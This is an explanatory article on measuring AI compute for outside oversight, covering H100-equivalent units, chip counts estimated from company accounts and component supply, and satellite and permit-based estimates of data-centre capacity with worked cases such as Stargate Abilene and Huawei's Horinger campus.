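# Compute accounting and hardware verification for third-party AI oversight

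## What compute accounting measures and why outsiders want it

Compute accounting means measuring the computing power, or "compute", available for artificial intelligence and attributing it to owners, users and uses. Most compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built or mainly used for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Outsiders such as research groups, newsletters, think tanks and governments do much of the counting. Because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, these outsiders estimate totals from company accounts, satellite images, customs records and court cases.

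Outsiders such as governments and independent auditors may want to know which organisations could train or run the most advanced models. They count chips because this capability is hard to observe directly. A model is a file and a training method is a few people's knowledge, and either can cross a border unnoticed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to verify them reliably to another party.

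Chips are easier to oversee, and the Board gives five reasons. Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of compute. The data centres that house it are large enough to detect. Chips can't be copied like data or code, so a seller can withhold them. Engineers can measure what a chip does. Few firms are involved, and one of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Chips are also expensive enough that large purchases show up in company accounts. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation outside China for $100 billion, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, works out at about $25,000 each. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, not including the buildings to house them.

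A chip count is therefore better evidence that an organisation is not training a frontier model than that it is. Training one requires access to a great many chips, but an organisation with that access may still lack the people or the data, or may be using the chips for something else. Access is also hard to define, since a developer can rent chips in another country, which the Board itself lists as a way around checks that depend on where hardware is.

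The idea of accounting for compute predates the current concern about frontier models. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, pointed out that companies account for money under generally accepted principles and that energy and carbon have their own standards, while compute had none. Some large firms logged their compute use by project, but their records were not comparable across the industry or, in some cases, between divisions of the same company. CSET wanted a standard partly to help managers and partly so that outsiders could match safeguards to the scale of a system.

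### Five questions and the parties who hold the answers

People often conflate how much compute exists, where it is, who owns it, and who uses it and for what, but the answers to these questions can differ widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to add up every source of supply, estimates that more than a third of the compute available to Chinese organisations is in data centres abroad, which they reach over the internet. A count of chips in China would miss that share. Ownership and use can also differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Google DeepMind cannot use a large part of the compute its parent company owns, because Google rents that part out or needs it for other products.

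The answers are spread across the companies in the supply chain. A chip designer, such as Nvidia, AMD or Huawei, knows how many chips of each model it has sold. The designer seldom makes the chips itself, and there may be another firm between it and the manufacturer. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how this works for the TPU: Google designs the architecture, Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders, and TSMC manufactures the chips. Server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro, then mount chips in the machines that data centres install. Most Nvidia servers seem to pass through such firms, so Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the final customer.

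The cloud owner buys the servers, runs the data centre and knows its tenants. The largest cloud owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. The developer trains the models on its own chips or rented ones, and is usually the only party with a full view of what the chips were doing. Governments and third-party auditors are outside the chain. Governments can license exports and compel reports. A third-party auditor is independent of the developer and checks the developer's claims with some access to non-public information. A group like Epoch AI is not an auditor in this sense, because it works from what companies, journalists and analysts have made public.

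Public evidence about Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, answers four of the five questions. You et al. could establish who designed the chips (Amazon), how many there are (about a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025), where they are (Indiana) and who uses them (Anthropic). The evidence does not answer the fifth question, which is what Anthropic ran on those chips in a given week.

### Work and capacity

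FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a total in FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the computation needed to train a model. Some laws use a training total in FLOP as the threshold for their duties. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the capacity of a chip or data centre, much as top speed does for a car.

The total compute used in a training run depends on how fast the cluster works and for how long. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in 2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest data centre on the same list, New Carlisle, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though larger sites have since opened. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 700,000 of them could perform 1.4 × 10²¹ and complete the Grok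 4 run in about 360,000 seconds, or four days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of peak speed, which raises the time to about ten days. A site a tenth of that size would need a little over three months. An overseer who caps the size of clusters therefore does not cap the size of training runs unless somebody also monitors how long the clusters work on one job.

Running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. It continues for as long as the model is in use, and it grows with the number of users. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, so counting chips doesn't show which they are used for. But the two put the most load on different parts of a chip, and the standard unit of compute suits training much better than inference.

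### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips one by one would treat a chip from 2020 and a chip from 2026 as the same thing. Researchers therefore convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database of chip volumes, defines it this way:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

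Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI compares chips using 8-bit numbers because it understands that the leading developers now widely use them for training as well as inference. If a chip can't handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit speed instead. In most cases, choosing 8-bit over 16-bit numbers changes the H100e count little, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves.

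The rates for some common chips follow. Those for the A100, the H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips are the totals in ChinaTalk's inventory, which builds on Epoch AI's data, divided by the numbers of chips.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 | ChinaTalk |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 2.3 | Epoch AI |
| H200 | Nvidia | about 1 (grouped with the H100) | Epoch AI |
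| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | ChinaTalk |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | about 0.67 | You and colleagues |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 | ChinaTalk |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | ChinaTalk |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | ChinaTalk |

Conversion matters because chip counts alone can understate growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The compute in those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are more powerful.

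That figure is a flow, the amount that arrives in a period, while the stock is everything that has accumulated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e when the database opened in January 2026, and ChinaTalk later cited an Epoch AI total of 20 million. Broadcom's shipments in one quarter thus equal a tenth of that stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At such rates, a census of chips is soon out of date, and an auditor who relies on last year's inventory misses most of the hardware.

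The "stock" that Epoch AI estimates consists of chips that sellers have delivered, some of which may not be installed and switched on for some time. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, reasoning that shipments from the last two years make up most of the total. It usually gives its estimates with a 90% interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value according to its model. The top of most of these intervals is about twice the bottom.

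### Where the unit misleads

Epoch AI describes the H100e as an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, and those specifications are sometimes uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the variant. For the 910C, You and colleagues found no published 8-bit figure and assumed twice the 16-bit one. According to ChinaTalk, nobody has yet shown how well Huawei's chips and software meet their specifications. The table's rates for the Ascend chips are therefore less reliable than the rest.

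Chips also do less work than they could. Utilisation is the share of their peak operations that goes into useful work on the model. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a typical range of 35–50% for well-optimised work and 10–20% for less optimised work, so two developers with identical fleets could differ up to fivefold in what they get done. Better software can also raise a fleet's output without any new purchase that an outsider could notice. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, for example, splits inference between two groups of chips, one for the arithmetic-heavy phase and one for the memory-heavy phase, which raises output without changing the H100e total. A reader of the essay also worried that somebody could put the idle half of a fleet to undeclared use. Workload accounting is meant to address this by checking whether declared computations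 use up the available chip time.

Memory is, I think it fair to say, the largest omission.

A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece the chip must read the model's parameters and stored intermediate results for all the text so far from memory. AI agents work through long tasks in many steps, which makes those stored results very large. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, observed in August 2026 that long agent sessions fill the fast memory attached to the chip, so operators have to move data to slower storage or other chips. The links between chips then matter as much as the chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that a system can leave both its arithmetic and its memory bandwidth underused because it has run out of memory capacity.

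Epoch AI groups the H100 and H200 together, and the two chips count equally in H100-equivalents (H100e), but the H100 has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB. If a chip's share of the model's parameters takes up 60 GB, the H100 has 20 GB left for agents' stored results and the H200 has 81 GB, enough for about four times as many agents at once.

Epoch AI has tried to fix this with an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. Li (2026) introduced it on 9 November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The first large result came nine days later, when Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the Index with the sales data and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. An average H100e could therefore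 do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so anyone following only the H100e total would have badly underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents.

The number of agents a chip can run depends on the model, so no index can give a fixed number of agents per chip. Li estimated from memory shipments that the chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper models (reported in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

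The choice of unit can also change a comparison between countries. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export limits, with little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, though it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 and other chips were counted as before, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute would rise from 2.8 million H100e to about 4.1 million. The lower figure is more sensible for judging who could train a frontier model, but it is probably too low for judging who could run a great many agents.

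The LessWrong essay goes further and proposes replacing the single unit with a separate model for each type of chip. Its best example is the chip designer Groq, whose processors keep their memory on the chip itself and so score zero on the usual measure of memory bandwidth, though they move data faster than Nvidia's B200. One commenter instead wanted a single measure, based on information theory, that would cover every kind of hardware. ChinaTalk argues that operations per second leave out much that matters but are what researchers have. That seems right for now, provided that whoever does the counting also publishes the number of chips of each model, so that others can redo the conversion when a better unit comes along. They could not do that with only a total in H100e.

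## Counting chips from company accounts

Listed chip companies have to publish their revenue, and dividing that revenue by the price per chip gives an estimate of how many chips they sold. Epoch AI built most of its sales database this way. The method works best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Nvidia also accounted for about 65% of the computing power that the main designers sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

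Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports as "Compute", which covers AI chips and servers but leaves out most networking equipment. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware, because a little comes from software and cloud services. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown by chip model, so Epoch AI estimates one from what Nvidia executives tell investors about how quickly a new generation is replacing the old one. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price, estimated from press reports and analysts, and multiplies the number of chips by the model's H100e rate. Because the prices and revenue shares are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each. The median result is the estimate,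 and the spread gives the 90% interval.

### One quarter, worked through

In the three months to late January 2025, Nvidia took $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation that follows Hopper. That was about a third of the total, which implies roughly $33 billion altogether. The H20, the chip for the Chinese market, made up about 13% of revenue in this period, and nearly all the rest came from the H100 and H200. With the middle of each of Epoch AI's price ranges, the quarter works out like this:

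| Chips | Revenue | Price range | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $11 billion | $33,000–42,000 | about 295,000 | about 750,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $17.7 billion | $25,000–32,000 | about 630,000 | about 630,000 |
| H20 | $4.3 billion | $10,000–15,000 | about 350,000 | about 53,000 |

Nvidia sold more H20s than Blackwell chips, but the H20s provided a fourteenth as much computing power. The estimated world total is therefore sensitive to errors in the Blackwell figures but barely affected by errors in the H20 figures.

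The price of a Blackwell chip is hard to estimate. Most of these chips reach customers in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, and the bank HSBC put it at $36,000. Part of that money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and part can go to other server makers. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. That price range gives an estimate of 262,000 to 333,000 chips for the quarter.

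Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each financial quarter's chips evenly over its months. Roughly two of these three months fell in 2024, which puts about 200,000 Blackwell chips in that year. Epoch AI lists 201,198 for the last calendar quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

### Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed total shipments through October 2025, excluding China, which can be used to test the model. He reported 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips. According to the small print, the Blackwell figure counts each of the two pieces of silicon in a package as a chip, so it represents 3 million packages.

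Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period. Together, these equal about 10.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which is 7% too low compared with 11.6 million.

The Hopper figures are not an independent test, although they look close. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, correcting a code error found in January 2026 pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back down. The revenue doesn't quite fit either. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, enough for 5 million chips at Nvidia's average price of about $25,000.

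Blackwell is the better test, and the model did worse on it. Even the upper ends of all the quarterly 90% intervals add up to 2.97 million chips, just short of Nvidia's 3 million. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper, less powerful Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumed, in which case the shortfall in computing power is smaller than 7%. Epoch AI did not settle which explanation is right. An error of this size is respectable for a method that relies on public information, but the interval was too narrow.

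### Chips that companies design for themselves

Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres. Most of the chips in the database have never been sold to an outside customer, so they have no market price. However, the accounts of Broadcom, a Google supplier, show part of what Google pays.

Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said that custom processors made up 65–70% of that revenue, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom, a figure that is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

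Epoch AI then estimates the price of each chip. For the TPUv7, the likely cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts adds up to between $4,600 and $5,500. Allowing for Broadcom's profit margin of perhaps 60%, Epoch AI arrives at a price of about $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. Two outside estimates are close to this, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50% more chips.

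The mix of TPU models matters even more than the price. In January 2026, Epoch AI consulted experts and revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how fast Google switches from one TPU model to the next. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%. For the third quarter of 2025, the top of the interval for the TPUv7 is more than three times the bottom, compared with 1.4 times for Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip.

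Broadcom's accounts are also becoming harder to use for counting chips. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported in September 2026 that Broadcom was increasing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of its 2025 financial year, and anyone estimating chip counts must now divide that revenue among more customers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* also noted the first production shipments of Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's own chip, neither of which has a known price.

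Amazon's chips are harder still to count, because Amazon does more of the design work itself and its outside partners earn relatively little from it. Epoch AI therefore began with data centres. It estimated that two large campuses, New Carlisle and another in Madison, Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To get a total, it had to guess how much of Anthropic's Trainium2 capacity was at those sites (70–85%) and how much of all Trainium2 capacity Anthropic used (60–90%). A model with these inputs gave 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Epoch AI published a higher figure, 2.5 million, in January 2026, and wrote in a note in the data that it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

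On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The count at the two campuses is compatible with Amazon's figure, but Epoch AI had allowed for about 1.5 million chips elsewhere, when there were probably fewer than half a million. Counting chips at known data centres gives good evidence for a minimum, but is a poor way to estimate the total. Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or already running.

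A single disclosure can make a company's chips much easier to count, as two Chinese designers show. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, stated in its 2025 annual report that it had sold 117,436 chips of all kinds. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 small chips for other devices and arrived at 110,000 AI chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI had to compare outside estimates. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it included only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

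### The check from the supply side

Another way to test these figures is to ask whether the industry could have made so many chips. An AI chip needs processors cut from silicon wafers, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an advanced packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data estimates how much of each the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon required. For packaging, the calculation is:

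packaging wafers needed = number of chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

The calculations for memory and processors are similar. Factories use these components weeks before a designer sells the finished chip, so Epoch AI dates the demand for them eight to ten weeks before the sale. It compares this demand with supply, which it estimates from the accounts of TSMC and the memory makers and from industry reports. Memory makers and analysts, for instance, put the world market for high-bandwidth memory at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

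In 2025 the four designers used an estimated 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Making 15% more chips of the same kinds would have required more high-bandwidth memory than the industry produced. The supply of processor wafers doesn't usefully limit estimates of chip production, because AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced wafers and designers could outbid phone and computer makers for more.

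The component that most limits chip production changes over time. The four designers used 98–99% of packaging capacity around the start of 2025 and 97% of the memory in the last quarter of 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced wafers to become scarcer as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to a newer manufacturing process.

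A supply limit can show that a count is too low, because the true number of chips can't exceed what the components allow. It is much less useful for showing that a count is too high, and checking against it would probably not have exposed the Trainium mistake. Amazon's chips used about 6% of the memory in 2025. The original estimate had nearly twice as many Trainium2 chips in that year, which would have raised the four designers' share from 90% to about 95%, still within the supply.

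Supply that the four designers don't account for can point to other buyers. In the last quarter of 2024, this was 36% of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory at the time, before US export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks in December. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter. An overseer could use the same method to look for a large buyer missing from the sales data, though unused capacity or an error in the model can leave a similar gap.

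Outside estimates are closer to Epoch AI's for Nvidia than for Google. JP Morgan calculated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. For 2025, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers for Broadcom and Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google's TPUs, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips for Meta. The supply check also lags behind the sales data. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still covered only 2024 and 2025, so the check does not yet include the much larger shipments of 2026.

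### World totals and growth

Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026. Its total stock figure of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and did not include all of the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated the stock at the end of 2025 to be about 20 million, more than half of it sold that year. Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025 add up to 4.5 million.

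The growth rate depends on the period. In Epoch AI's data from January 2026, quarterly sales grew 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) gives a lower rate of about 2.5-fold since 2024, because that period leaves out the surge in sales after ChatGPT's release. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin chips by July 2026.

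If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e, sellers added about 13 million in the first half of 2026, bringing the stock to about 33 million. Extrapolating from Li's finding that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year gives about 31 million for mid-2026. Both estimates are extrapolations that rely on much of the same data, so their agreement is only modestly reassuring.

### What sales figures leave out

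Epoch AI doesn't track gaming chips or the AI chips of Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. It estimates that the omitted AI chips make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. Revenue figures also leave out chips that a company has made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equal to 3.5% of the world total at the time.

Epoch AI's total includes retired chips, but they make little difference. If owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, about 1.6 million H100e, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been 8% smaller. Installation delays matter more. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 4.5 million H100e, so if the average delay between delivery and first use were three months, more than a fifth of the stock would not yet have been running.

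Company accounts also do not show where chips are or what they are used for. Nvidia's revenue is the same whether a server maker ships its machines to Texas or Malaysia, so estimates of each country's share of chips rely on customs records, and estimates of each owner's share require further evidence.

A small percentage error in a world total amounts to a large number of chips. The 7% gap between Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's statement is nearly 900,000 H100e, more than the entire New Carlisle campus has. Someone could therefore divert enough chips for one of the world's largest data centres without an outsider being able to detect it from the total.

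## Observing data centres with satellite images, permits and power figures

Satellite images can help show where chips are, which company accounts cannot. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible to satellites. The size of this equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw, which in turn indicates how many chips there are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which launched a public dataset built this way in November 2025, points out that such large cooling equipment is hard to hide.

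### From cooling fans to chips

The analyst first has to find the site. Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then searches satellite images for the exact location. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked for newly cleared land in Madison County and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

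Permits add details that satellite images lack. A US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute, and the application may include the number of generators, blueprints and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less, so an estimate based only on generators can be too low.

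The next step is to estimate IT power, the electrical power that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other facility loads:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. For seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water flow, as stated in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

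The last step converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the other computing equipment. For Nvidia's GB200 servers they multiply to 1.74, so every watt a chip uses requires another 0.74 watts for this equipment. The images don't show which chips are inside, so unless a company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

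### Stargate Abilene, worked through

OpenAI uses the eight-building campus at Abilene, Texas, and Oracle owns the chips there. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, workers began clearing land for the first two buildings around 31 May 2024. By late June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers. On 26 September, cars were parked in neat rows beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Four days later, Crusoe, the data-centre company behind the project, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI estimated that Building 1 began operating on 26 September, 16 months after the land clearing began.

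Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. This is consistent with the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe had reported, because total power includes cooling and other overheads, which typically add about 40% at a site like this.

The power per chip can be estimated using data from a different site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a SpaceX securities filing that gives about 210 MW for 110,000 chips of the same type, or 1.9 kW each including the server. Adding 14% for other computing equipment brings this to 2.2 kW. At that rate, 103 MW supports about 47,000 chips, or 120,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), close to Epoch AI's figures for the building of 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e. All eight buildings together come to 824 MW and just over a million H100e.

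The power figure is the largest source of error here. If the highest of the six estimates were right, each building could hold 29% more chips. Counting only one of the site's power sources would cause a larger error. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, found permits for 360 MW of gas turbines at Abilene, but the campus needs more than twice that and also draws power from the grid.

Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW per building. This confirms the power figure but does not test the cooling model, because the 103 MW figure originally came from Crusoe. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the campus's computing power. Epoch AI counts them as running from 1 November because Building 8 looked in March as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and it assumes that Building 3 started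 seven months after that, in April. However, Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, which would push the last two buildings to late November.

Most sites have fewer disclosures than Abilene, so their power estimates depend more on the cooling model. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same cases. Epoch AI estimates that, overall, 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

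### How much of the world the datasets cover

An earlier dataset relied mainly on what owners had announced. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled about 500 systems from company statements, web searches and the Top500, a list of supercomputers to which owners submit entries voluntarily. They estimated that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's capacity. It included about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's.

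Pilz and colleagues considered their country shares, with 75% of capacity in the United States and 15% in China, fairly reliable because they could check them against other data. But the Chinese figures are sensitive to missing data. China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and they could not tell whether this was real or caused by gaps in the data. They had found only 110,000 H100 equivalents in China for March 2025, so one more large site could have changed the Chinese figures considerably.

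Epoch AI's dataset has grown quickly, though it is still mostly American. In July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites and roughly 27% of the world's AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*). By September it covered 86 sites and 44% (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). A later Epoch AI count has 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The latest estimate of coverage, for 3 December, is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

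### Horinger and the comparison with Colossus 2

The method can also be used with fewer documents, as at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. It excludes the northern zone because that zone had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

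Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. In one image, water vapour hung over a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which moving fans produce because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that the buildings are 76% full, the reported average for data centres in the area, and so estimates that 170 MW is in use.

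Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales four months before each building opened to estimate that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate would be about 107,000 H100e if the buildings were full.

The study put Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis that is the largest in the world, using Epoch AI's August figure of 1.11 million H100e for Colossus 2. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised that figure to 1.475 million, which puts Horinger at 5.5%. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100e, or 8% of the newer Colossus 2 figure.

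Epoch AI's figures for five sites show how much the conversion from power to compute depends on the chips:

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.8 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei (estimate) | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 |
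| Huawei Horinger | Huawei (estimate) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |

At Abilene's rate of H100e per megawatt, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100e instead of 81,000. Assuming Ascend chips is fairly safe at Horinger, because Huawei has an obvious reason to fill its own campus with its own chips. It is less safe at Bayin Ulanqab, where the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, which doesn't design Ascend chips. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that site would have about 270,000 H100e. Estimates for Chinese sites therefore depend partly on assumptions about which chips have reached China.

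### How small or scattered a site can be

Small size is not much of an obstacle once an analyst knows where a site is, and the dataset includes some sites below 50 MW. Finding small sites is harder, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the dataset could be missing many below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of compute.

One such site, with 100 MW of IT power, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, it would support about 46,000 Blackwell chips, or 115,000 H100e. The site would cost about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's usual rate, so an overseer might notice the spending before noticing the building itself.

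A company could also spread the work over several sites. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained on more than one supercomputer, and suggest that analysts may have to measure a company's total compute instead of its largest system. Epoch AI's dataset is not designed to show which sites work together. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

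The cooling model fails on some buildings that nobody has tried to hide. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. Epoch AI's error rates come largely from sites that companies announced or filed permits for, so they are weak evidence about what a government could find if an owner disguised the cooling equipment.

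An inspectorate also couldn't simply copy the published method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its comparable model to private clients.

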